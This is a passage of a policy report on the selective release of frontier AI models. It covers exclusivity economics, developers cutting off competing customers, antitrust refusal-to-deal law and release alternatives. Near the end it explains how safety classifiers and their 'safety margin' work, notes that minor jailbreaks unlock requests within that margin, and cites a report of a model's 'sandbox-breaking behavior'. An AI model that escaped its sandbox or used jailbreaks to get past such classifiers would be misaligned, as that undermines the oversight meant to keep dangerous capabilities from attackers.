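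Selective release can therefore leave customers better off than if the developer had withheld the model, as its defenders say, but worse off than under equal access, as its critics say. Which comparison matters depends on whether equal access would have been safe at the time.

### When exclusivity pays

In the same example, suppose the developer charges a fixed fee and tells each firm that its competitor will get access if the firm refuses. A firm offered exclusive access would earn 784 with the model and 256 if only its competitor had it, so it will pay up to 528. If the developer sells to both, each firm would earn 576 with access and 256 without it, so each will pay up to 320. That is 640 in total, so the developer earns more by selling to both.

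If the model is powerful enough, however, the developer earns more by selling access to only one firm. Suppose access cuts the unit cost from 100 to 50. A firm with exclusive access earns about 2,844 and its competitor only 11, so the firm will pay up to 2,833 for exclusivity. If both have access, each earns about 1,344 and will pay up to 1,333, for a total of 2,667. Customers pay about 103 when one firm has exclusive access, compared with about 87 when both have access.

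For a cost reduction of *d*, the most the developer can charge is:

- for exclusive access, *d*(120 + *d*) ÷ 3;
- for selling to both, 160*d* ÷ 3.

Exclusivity pays more when *d* is above 40. (The formulas apply up to 60, where the firm without access stops producing.) When its advantage is large enough, the chosen firm has the market almost to itself, and a near-monopoly earns more than two competitors do together. So the commercial case for exclusivity grows stronger as a capability becomes more powerful, and the safety case often does too, which makes the two motives even harder to tell apart.

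The example shows a temptation that could arise with a stronger model. Anthropic doesn't appear to have sold exclusivity in Project Glasswing in April, since it published one price and admitted companies that compete with each other.

### What the example leaves out

A developer short of computing power may be unable to serve both firms properly, so it can't earn the 640. It then has to choose one firm, give each a smaller share, or raise its price. Having few partners isn't evidence, in that case, that the developer wanted to restrict competition.

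The example also assumes that access helps only the firm that has it, but in security some of the benefit spills over to others. When Microsoft repairs Windows, its competitors' office computers become safer too. Mosk also found that experienced bug hunters moved from partners' code to other companies' products. Suppose access saves firm 1 12 per unit and the spillover saves firm 2 half as much, cutting firm 2's cost from 100 to 94. Firm 2 then sells 20 units and earns 400, as it did before anyone had the model, and the price falls to 114. With a larger spillover, firm 2 would gain from its competitor's access. But a competitor's better product or stronger reputation doesn't spill over, so the effect depends on how partners use the model.

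If the profits in the table are annual and only firm 1 has access for the first six months, firm 2 earns 72 less over those months than if neither had the model. Once both have it, firm 2 earns 176 a year more than if neither did, so it makes up the loss in about five months. But if firm 1 has used its head start to learn how to cut its cost to 80, while firm 2 gets only to 88, firm 2's annual gain drops to about 55 and it needs nearly 16 months to recover. A lead from learning usually shrinks, so recovery would probably take between five and 16 months.

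### Why developers enter their customers' markets

Developers may need more income than they can earn by selling access to models. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify the prices investors paid for their shares in spring 2026. If investors want a return of 15% a year and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, the two would need combined annual revenue of $2.79 trillion after ten years. With a 10% return and a 40% margin, they would need $733 billion. Their reported sales that spring were running at about $71 billion a year. Higher valuations under discussion by October would roughly double both requirements.

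Peterson doesn't rule out that selling access could bring in that much. But the gains from a new technology often go to whoever controls the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution or customer relationships. A developer whose model helps discover a profitable drug may earn only token fees, while the drug company earns the rest. The developer can try to get more by asking for royalties, buying part of the business or selling a finished product itself.

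Selective release has become a competition issue mostly because AI developers also sell products that compete with their customers' products. Programmers were already using Claude through Cursor, a coding application built largely on Anthropic's models, when Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held over 70% of it, according to figures in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Cursor had become both a major customer of Anthropic and one of its main competitors.

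Several companies' shares fell sharply after Anthropic added tools for legal and financial work in early 2026. Thomson Reuters fell 15.8% in a day, its largest drop on record, while LegalZoom fell 19.7% and RELX, which owns the legal database company LexisNexis, fell 14% (CNN, 2026). Days later, the financial data company FactSet fell 10% after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 (Fortune, 2026). The falls show that investors feared competition from a supplier, but not that the companies had lost customers. Brookings thought the falls were probably an overreaction, because most law firms and financial companies would still want an outside vendor to check software they rely on.

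Something similar is happening in security, where by late May Anthropic was selling its own code scanner, Claude Security, while giving Mythos Preview to vendors of security products. The tools it shared with customers' security teams included instructions that partners had helped to write. This spreads useful knowledge to firms that weren't chosen, which should help competition between customers. But it also means a partner can help its supplier improve a product that may one day compete with the partner's own. There is no public evidence that Anthropic took confidential information from partners for this purpose.

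### Four cut-offs

Between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic cut off three companies and OpenAI gave notice to another. Each of the four companies was a competitor or had links to one.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a start-up whose coding application used the model. The State of AI reports that Windsurf had less than five days' notice. (Brookings dates the cutoff to April, but other accounts agree on June.) OpenAI was then expected to buy Windsurf, though the purchase later fell through. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Brookings notes that Anthropic was also building up Claude Code, which it wanted to sell to the same customers. Either motive could have led to the decision.

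In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Such comparisons can benefit the public, especially on safety, but they can also help a developer improve a competing model, which Anthropic's terms prohibit.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor. Brookings says xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its own model. According to The State of AI, an xAI co-founder told staff that Anthropic's models had stopped responding and that the team would lose some productivity. Cursor itself kept access, so a developer can exclude even a competitor that buys through another company.

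OpenAI's dispute with Cursor began after SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models, bought Cursor for $60 billion. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) reports that the purchase closed on 14 August and that OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also says that 76 days was the longest notice OpenAI's contract allowed.

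The Chinese journalist Bao Yilong notes in *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌* that OpenAI blamed its decision to cut off Cursor on Twitter's conduct after Musk bought it, but didn't say what Twitter had done. Musk replied that he didn't care. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the two companies were discussing a solution. Anthropic, which had cut off Windsurf a year earlier, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

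Market researchers at IDC (2026) saw a commercial benefit for OpenAI, because the cut-off would remove a leading alternative to Codex, its own coding tool. Anthropic would also benefit, since staying in Cursor gave Claude another way to reach programmers. A developer's concern about contracts can be sincere even when acting on it helps the developer's own product. Outsiders cannot easily assess OpenAI's accusation because OpenAI gave no specifics, whereas Anthropic gave a specific reason for cutting off OpenAI.

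### When a refusal shuts out a competitor

Foreclosure means harming rivals by denying them an input or customers, or by giving them worse terms. Economists usually ask whether a supplier can do this, whether it has an incentive to, and how it would affect buyers.

An AI developer's ability to shut a customer out of the market depends on the customer's alternatives. OpenAI had little such power over Cursor, because OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic and Anthropic was offering more capacity. IDC notes that users could also still connect OpenAI's supported models with their own accounts. Losing the contractual right to future OpenAI models was more serious for Cursor, since nobody knew how much better those models would be. Windsurf was more vulnerable than Cursor because it had only days to arrange a replacement.

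A developer's incentive to stop supplying its model to a competing application depends on how many customers it would gain. Suppose a competitor's coding application has 100,000 users. The developer earns $10 a month per user by supplying the model, and would earn $25 a month from each user who switched to its own application. If it stops supplying the model, it loses $1 million a month and needs 40,000 users to switch to break even. If the competitor quickly connects another model and only 10,000 users switch, the developer gains only $250,000 a month. It might still accept the loss if it expected to weaken a dangerous competitor for years.

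A cut-off can hurt the target without doing much harm to buyers. If programmers have other good tools at similar prices, losing one does them limited harm. If a cut-off discourages investors from backing any start-up that depends on a supplier's model, the harm could be larger but much harder to see. None of the four cases has produced good public evidence of higher prices or fewer new products.

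When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it had more ability to disadvantage outsiders than Brookings' March analysis suggested, because no public model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Its incentive to harm excluded security vendors was weaker, because Claude Security was at first a small product that ran on public models. That incentive grew in August, when Anthropic began selling scans by Mythos 5.

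A developer might also favour its investors, or investors might expect early access in return for their money. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were all launch partners, and all have invested in Anthropic or agreed to. The economic consultancy Fideres puts Amazon's commitment at up to $33 billion and NVIDIA's at up to $10 billion. But these companies also make software and equipment used almost everywhere, so a programme that chose partners by importance would probably have included them anyway. Choosing a medium-sized investor with unremarkable software would have been much stronger evidence of favouritism.

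The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* is more critical, warning of "foreclosure through selective access" that favours large companies in cloud computing, security and finance. It says the Mythos release can confer an undue advantage but doesn't measure that advantage, so the warning is a reason to investigate, not evidence that outsiders lost business.

### How far other models limit exclusion

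The OECD also found strong competition between developers. Eight now offer a model with the best performance available at its price, up from two about three years earlier. Few models keep that position for more than a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. In such a market, a developer that treated customers badly would probably lose them.

But these figures cover models that customers can buy through the cloud at a known price, so they are weak evidence about a capability that the developer withholds. A security vendor can choose from dozens of cheap models and still lack access to the one its competitor is using.

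Fideres expects businesses to become tied to a model through connectors, specialised agents and trained staff, so a competing model would have to be much better for them to switch. However, AI may make switching easier by converting one company's tools to work with another's model. Microsoft built its security system so that it could easily switch models, but smaller companies may not have planned for this.

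Open-weight models put the firmest limit on the effects of selective release, because their developers can't recall them. Around the July release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, futures linked to the value of Anthropic fell 1.8% and those linked to OpenAI fell 5.0%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Shares in two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell much further. Other news may have contributed, but the pattern suggests that investors expected Kimi K3 to take more business from similar Chinese developers than from the American leaders.

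An open-weight model also does more to shorten an exclusion than to reduce the harm at the start. A vendor without Mythos Preview could download GLM-5.3 at the end of August, too late to help it win a contract in May. The risk would be greater if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refused the same company, each for its own reasons. Those three received almost 90% of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025, according to Brookings. The excluded company could still use an open-weight model, but competitors might sign its customers to long contracts before that model caught up.

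## Does competition law limit whom a developer may refuse?

A company can seldom force a developer to sell to it. In both the United States and the European Union, a firm may normally choose its customers without giving a reason. The law on refusal to deal, or declining to sell to a particular buyer, makes exceptions for firms with great market power, which American courts call monopolists and European courts call dominant. Both systems are much stricter when several firms agree on whom to refuse.

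### The American cases

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits monopolising a market. A firm may lawfully hold a monopoly it won with a better product, but it breaks the law if it gains or keeps one by shutting out competitors. A refusal to deal occasionally counts as shutting out competitors.

In Otter Tail (1973), a power company with a monopoly on transmission refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to supply their own residents, or to carry it for them. The Supreme Court ruled against the company. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, Kades (2023) considers the critical fact to be that the company had provided both services to other customers.

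In Aspen Skiing (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell that competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up a profitable arrangement and easy sales without a convincing business reason.

Antitrust claims over refusals to deal with competitors became much harder to win after Trinko (2004). Congress had required Verizon to share parts of its telephone network with competitors, and Verizon had not fully complied. The Supreme Court held that this failure did not violate antitrust law. Verizon had never offered the services voluntarily, so the Court could infer little about its motives from its reluctance to share them. The Court also described Aspen Skiing as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

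Some lower courts have used the broader essential-facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must share something its competitors can't do without. In a 1983 case against AT&T, a federal appeals court required proof that a monopolist controlled the facility, that competitors couldn't reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist had refused to let them use it, and that sharing was feasible. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine. In *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), Hovenkamp calls the present standard "virtually impossible to satisfy" and reports that no plaintiff had won a refusal case since Trinko.

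Kades, then an official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, read Trinko more narrowly. In 2021 a district court had dismissed a case against Facebook under a test that required a plaintiff to show earlier dealings with the competitor, continued dealings with others, and a short-term loss that made sense only as a way to drive the competitor out. Kades pointed out that Otter Tail would fail this test, and also argued that a monopolist that sells only to customers who agree to avoid its competitors isn't refusing to deal, so the lenient rule doesn't protect it. This second argument would apply to a developer that gave early access only to firms that stopped using other developers' models. Cisco had early access from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither seems to have imposed such a condition on it.

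### Bronner and Android Auto

European law is somewhat friendlier to the company left out. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm to abuse its position. The leading case on refusals, Bronner (1998), concerned a small Austrian newspaper that wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice set strict conditions for ordering access:

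- the service must be indispensable to the competitor's business, with no actual or potential substitute;
- the refusal must be likely to eliminate competition from that firm;
- the dominant firm must have no objective justification.

The newspaper lost because it could still be distributed by post and through shops and kiosks, even if these were less convenient. To be unlawful, a refusal involving intellectual property must also have kept a new product off the market, according to Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024).

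In February 2025 the Court limited when these conditions apply. The energy company Enel wanted its app for finding charging stations to work on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian authority fined it more than €102 million (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). Google argued that the app was doing well without Android Auto, so access couldn't be indispensable. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), the Court held that access didn't have to be indispensable, because Google had built the platform for other companies to use as well as itself. Google could still refuse on security or technical grounds (Clifford Chance, *EU Court Rules*, 2025).

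It can be hard to tell whether a firm built something for others to use. *Landmark judgment in refusal to deal doctrine* discusses this uncertainty and argues that courts shouldn't extend the ruling beyond digital platforms.

### The WhatsApp order

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta's own assistant as the only one on WhatsApp. In March Meta readmitted the others for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban.

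On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes Meta's ban as, at first sight, a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for third parties and previously opened to them. The Commission had used its present power to issue temporary orders in a competition case only once before, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

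The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. In October the Commission published its full decision, in which it rejected Meta's arguments that competitors didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban (summarized in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The Commission has not yet made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

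There are good reasons to treat a withdrawal differently from a first refusal. A firm that has already served outsiders has shown that it can, and it presumably expected to profit from doing so. Outsiders may also have built businesses that depend on the service. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the Commission can therefore prove an abuse more easily than after a first refusal. Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable. That view is hard to reconcile with the Android Auto ruling, unless Meta can show that it didn't really build the interface for others.

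The companies asking for access to WhatsApp included AI developers. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had been available there, may later face the same arguments from companies that want access to its models.

### Customers who don't compete with the developer

None of these cases concerned early access to an AI model, so applying them to Project Glasswing involves some guesswork. The OECD has warned about such access, and some banks asked whether JPMorganChase had an unfair advantage, but these were not legal complaints.

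Most organisations that Anthropic left out in April 2026 didn't compete with it. An excluded bank competes with JPMorganChase, and Anthropic doesn't gain a monopoly in banking by refusing it, so the bank would have little chance under Section 2. In Europe it could try a different part of Article 102, which forbids a dominant firm from treating equivalent customers differently and so putting some at a competitive disadvantage. The bank would have to show that the two banks were in comparable positions and that the difference in treatment affected competition between them. The effect on competition would be hard to show, because few people choose a bank for its code.

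Security vendors and makers of coding tools are better placed to complain, because they compete with Anthropic's Claude Security and Claude Code. Refusing them access can directly help those products.

### Is the developer dominant?

The European Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuses in September 2026. Under the guidelines, dominance is generally unlikely when a firm's market share is below 40%, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). Brookings cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a high figure. American courts usually require a market share well above half to find dominance.

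A complainant would prefer a narrower market, such as models that can build working exploits at the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had nearly all of that market in April 2026. But a firm is dominant only if it can act largely without regard to competitors and customers. Anthropic's lead over open-weight models lasted only months, which limited its freedom to do that, so it probably wasn't legally dominant. By contrast, the Commission found that Meta had apparently been dominant since at least January 2023, more than three years before the order. A developer that stayed two years ahead could well be dominant.

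### Is the model indispensable?

Under Bronner, a competitor that has a substitute must use it, even if it is inferior. In the spring, GPT-5.5 was probably good enough for a security vendor that mainly wanted to find flaws. A penetration-testing firm had a better argument because it needs exploits, but it would still have had to show that it couldn't compete using any other model, not just that it had lost some contracts.

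A substitute that arrives five months late may still count as a potential substitute. The excluded firm could reply that by then its customers will have signed long contracts with someone else. The Commission accepted a similar point in the WhatsApp case, where it feared that competition would be lost before its investigation ended.

Even an urgent order can take months. The Commission issued the WhatsApp order nearly eight months after Meta announced the ban and nearly five months after it took effect. At that pace, a complaint about Mythos Preview might have produced an order just as GLM-5.3 became free to download. The law is better suited to cases where a developer excludes the same competitor from one model after another.

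### Did the company have access before?

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so the firms it refused in April had never had access to it. Anthropic's position therefore resembles Verizon's in Trinko, except that Verizon had not sold the disputed services to anyone, whereas Anthropic sold Mythos Preview to chosen partners, some of which competed with the firms it left out. An American plaintiff would therefore rely on Otter Tail.

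A cut-off like Windsurf's is closer to Aspen Skiing and the WhatsApp case, because Windsurf had been a customer. An American court would ask whether Anthropic lost money by ending the sales. In the earlier example of a developer that stops supplying a competing application, the net loss of $750,000 a month would suggest the developer expected a later payoff from weakening its competitor. But Windsurf could turn to other models, and Anthropic could point to OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf as its reason.

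It isn't clear how a court would treat a developer that keeps selling a company its old models but denies it the new one. If the service is access to the developer's models in general, the company has lost part of what it had. If each model is a separate product, the developer is refusing to supply something it never sold the company, and the company faces the stricter test. Because AI models age so quickly, the court's choice between these definitions could decide the case.

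### Does security justify the refusal?

Even a dominant developer could defend a refusal on security grounds. That defence would have been strong for Mythos Preview in April, because independent tests showed that the model could carry out serious attacks and Anthropic had no safeguards it considered good enough for general release.

European law generally requires a restriction to go no further than its purpose demands. A developer that refuses a competitor altogether might have to explain why it couldn't offer a version with more safeguards, or let the competitor buy finished scans. Its defence would be weaker if it admitted one vendor and refused another that had passed the same checks, or if it kept the restriction after an equally dangerous model was free to download. A shortage of chips could justify limiting the number of customers, but it wouldn't explain why the ones left out were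 all competitors. The simplest defence is that export law required the refusal.

| Question | Facts that help the developer | Facts that help the excluded company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the developer dominant? | Competitors catch up within months | The lead lasts for years, or customers can't switch |
| Is the model indispensable? | A weaker model can do the job | No other model can, or every leading developer refuses |
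| Did the company have access before? | Only vetted users ever had the model | The developer sold to the company, then cut it off |
| Does security justify refusal? | The danger is proven and everyone faces the same checks | The company passed the checks, or the danger is already public |

On the known facts, a claim against the April launch would probably fail in both systems. The strongest claim would come from a competing application maker in Europe that had long bought a dominant developer's models and lost access to them without a credible security reason.

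### Proposals for new duties

Zapata Sevilla wants courts to keep a strict standard for compelling access to AI models. Since European courts were already moving away from requiring that access be indispensable, the article suggests that courts focus on the developer's justification for refusing. A court would find abuse only if objective evidence left no explanation but a wish to exclude competitors. Under this test, selective release would nearly always be lawful, because developers usually have a plausible safety reason alongside their commercial ones.

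Hovenkamp distinguishes two kinds of refusal, using the example of a company that owns the only satellites for fast rural internet. If the company refuses to let a rival use the satellites to sell a competing internet service, it protects its original monopoly. Hovenkamp calls this a primary refusal and thinks the law should rarely intervene, because nobody would build satellites if they had to share them with competitors. If the company also sells internet telephone calls and blocks other calling services from its network, it extends its monopoly into a second market. Hovenkamp calls this a secondary refusal and wants courts to treat it more like tying, in which a firm makes customers buy one product to get another.

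This distinction works fairly well for AI. Anthropic's decision to stop OpenAI from using Claude to test GPT-5 was close to a primary refusal, because both companies sell models. Refusing to supply a model to a coding application because the application competes with Claude Code would be a secondary refusal. But the two can overlap. Now that SpaceX owns Cursor, a duty to supply Cursor's application might also help SpaceX improve Grok through distillation.

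Brookings reports that the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, proposes banning developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers. The rule would apply without a lengthy inquiry into whether a model is indispensable. Developers could still refuse a company with poor security, but not one that had met the same conditions as an approved competitor. The rule could also affect ordinary contracts. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build a competing "product or service", which is broader than the restrictions on building competing models that Brookings quotes from Google and OpenAI.

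It is hard to decide which customers are similar. Anthropic's 100-million-person test treats two vendors of similar products differently if one is much larger, and a court would have to decide whether that is reasonable. A developer could also satisfy the ban by withholding the model from everyone or keeping it for its own staff, which would leave defenders worse off. Brookings thinks the proposal would need a new American law, which it considers unlikely in the current political climate.

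### The effect on investment

The main objection to all such duties is that developers will invest less if they have to share the results. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, it earns $24 billion, so expected earnings are $12 billion and the project is worthwhile. If a duty to supply competitors cuts earnings from a successful model to $18 billion, expected earnings fall to $9 billion and the developer shouldn't start. Zapata Sevilla makes the related point that regulators notice large companies' successes and forget failures such as Windows Phone.

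In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that protecting incentives to invest doesn't justify requiring that access be indispensable when a firm has built a platform for others to use. Hovenkamp likewise thinks that imposing a duty to supply does much less harm after a secondary refusal, because the owner keeps the profits from its original invention. That may be too optimistic for AI, because developers may need the income from their own applications to pay for their models, and a duty to supply competing applications would reduce that income.

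On the other hand, an application maker will invest less if its supplier can cut it off as soon as it succeeds. A duty to keep supplying existing customers, at the normal price and with an exception for security, would protect some of that investment and burden the developer relatively little. But to enforce it, a judge would have to decide the price, the customer's share of scarce chips and the necessary safeguards, perhaps again for every new model.

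### When firms act together

A firm that is free to refuse a customer on its own can break the law by agreeing with other firms to refuse that customer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty cover agreements between firms, and American courts treat a joint refusal, or group boycott, much more harshly than a refusal by one firm.

Anthropic and OpenAI can independently decide that a security firm is too risky, even using similar criteria, without making an agreement, but if they agree to refuse it, they may have organised a boycott. The same risk arises if an existing partner asks a developer to keep out one of its competitors and the developer agrees. A developer that consults partners about new members, as Anthropic did in June, would be wise to make the decision itself and record its reasons.

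Partners that compete with each other can generally share technical details of flaws, fixes, attack methods and ways of running the model. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and distinguished it from sharing prices, output or business plans. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could therefore compare how well a harness works, but they shouldn't discuss what to charge for assessments with Mythos 5 or which customers each will pursue.

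Agreements about timing need more care. Two vendors that delay publishing a flaw until both have a fix are protecting their users. If they also agreed to delay a new product, they would limit competition in a way that fixing the flaw doesn't require.

Public coordination can also lead to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development for the sake of safety. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some of the discussions. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI added that the companies needn't wait for an exemption.

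Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued under Section 1, claiming that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

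These are allegations, and executives who support the same idea in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything. The suit also concerns the pace of development, not early access. But developers that want common rules on whom to admit could face a similar claim, especially if a company they all refuse is also a competitor. American firms can reduce the risk by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, though private parties can still sue after a favourable answer.

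## What are the alternatives to selective release?

The companies Anthropic left out in April 2026 probably had no legal right to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic could have released the model in other ways. Some alternatives would give people something different, such as a version with stronger safeguards or a list of flaws instead of the model. Others would still limit access but change who grants it or the rule for granting it.

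The alternatives can be compared by whether they keep the capability from attackers, how many defenders can use it, whether they spread operational practice, and who chooses the participants. Anthropic's selective release in the spring kept Mythos Preview from nearly all attackers and gave strong defenders a lot of practice, but only about 200 organisations got access, and Anthropic did most of the choosing. A survey of some of those organisations counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Nobody knows how many of these they would have found with models already on sale.

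### General release with safeguards

Fable, which anyone can buy, and Mythos, which only approved users get, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic has charged the same price per token for both since November, so it isn't selling the restricted version as a premium product.

Fable's most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and stop the answer if the work looks dangerous. A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, and making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. Anthropic chose to block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Fable's classifiers stop clearly dangerous work, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also stop some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin.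 A minor jailbreak usually unlocks only requests within this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, but it thinks nobody can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Because some jailbreaks will get through, developers and officials need a way to judge how serious each one is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. An agreed scale might have shortened the June dispute between Anthropic and the government over how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

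The evidence on wrongly blocked work is patchy. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US interpreted this as a 5% false-alarm rate but found a much higher rate in testing, where the safeguards often sent questions containing ordinary terms such as "CVE" and "impact analysis" to an older model, Opus 4.8. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic's figure covers all sessions and most of them have nothing to do with security. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 sessions concern security, and the classifiers interrupt only 36 sessions, all of them about security. They would then interrupt 3.6% of all sessions but 90% of security sessions.

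Anthropic has since reduced the problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If they are, many of the earlier blocks fell on harmless work. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. A month before Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on its general models as conservative enough to "block most cyber work".

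Customers of the general version can still review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. This is useful, but it gives security teams little practice in the work that made Mythos Preview unusual. The developer also keeps considerable power, since it decides which tasks to block for everyone.

### Broad verification of identity

Anthropic's Defense Access tier lifts some of these blocks for people who prove who they are and what security work they do, as does the lower of OpenAI's two tiers. Many more defenders can qualify this way than by invitation, and an approved organisation has no default limit on users. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), verified government security teams can also use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for American public bodies.

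Approving more users gives criminals more chances to get access. Suppose one approved account in 1,000 belongs to a criminal or is taken over by one. Among 200 accounts there would probably be none, but among 200,000 there would be about 200. A developer can limit the damage by monitoring use and holding back the most dangerous functions, as Anthropic does by leaving exploit development out of Defense Access. To make accounts harder to steal, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access users from 15 December and stop accepting long-lived access keys.

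Verification spreads more practice than any other option that keeps attackers out, because users direct the model themselves. They may not need the best model. Pogorelec reports that when Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 published vulnerabilities again, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, although both may have read about some of these flaws in training. New flaws may be a harder test. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the bugs it confirmed from Mythos had been missed by every other leading model it tried.

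### Scanning as a service

A developer can also use the model on a customer's behalf and hand over only the results, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. Anthropic argues that a model is most dangerous when users can steer it directly, and much less dangerous when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch.

Claude Security scans the customer's connected code repositories in full, then scans changes as thoroughly as their risk and complexity warrant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*, explains that the service also drafts a threat model from the code, which the customer's team can correct. It marks a flaw as fixed when a repair appears in the code and reopens the entry if the flaw comes back. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a separate check tries to disprove each finding before it reaches the team, and a person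 has to approve every patch.

By Anthropic's count, thousands of organisations had used Claude Security to find more than a million vulnerabilities by October, KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) reports. The service ran on public models from April until late August, so an unknown share of these were found without Mythos. It is still in beta and open only to customers on Enterprise plans. It also doesn't offer zero data retention, under which Anthropic would keep no copy of what a customer submits. That may rule it out for some banks and government contractors.

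A list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. Anthropic intends the service for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source program into a private repository. A criminal who got hold of an Enterprise account could perhaps scan the copy and then use another model to write exploits. This takes more steps than asking Mythos for an attack, and Anthropic has a record of who ordered the scan.

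Claude Security gives customers more practice than one might expect, because they have to develop the habits that lasted longest among the early Glasswing users, which concerned their own code, checks and repairs. The director of security at Vanta, a software company, said the findings matched its priorities once the team had written its own risk policy into the threat model. Tenable had learned much the same lesson by running Mythos Preview itself. But Claude Security's customers don't learn how to direct the model or build a harness. Their notes and threat models also accumulate inside Anthropic's product, which may make it harder to move to a competitor later.

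### Published tools and methods

Some of what early users learned is already public, including Cisco's specification and Cloudflare's guide to building a harness. On request, Anthropic gives trusted security teams the tools it made for Glasswing partners. It also offers a Claude Security plug-in to all Claude Code users, but the plug-in runs on whichever models the user's account includes, so a firm without Mythos can use the method only with other models.

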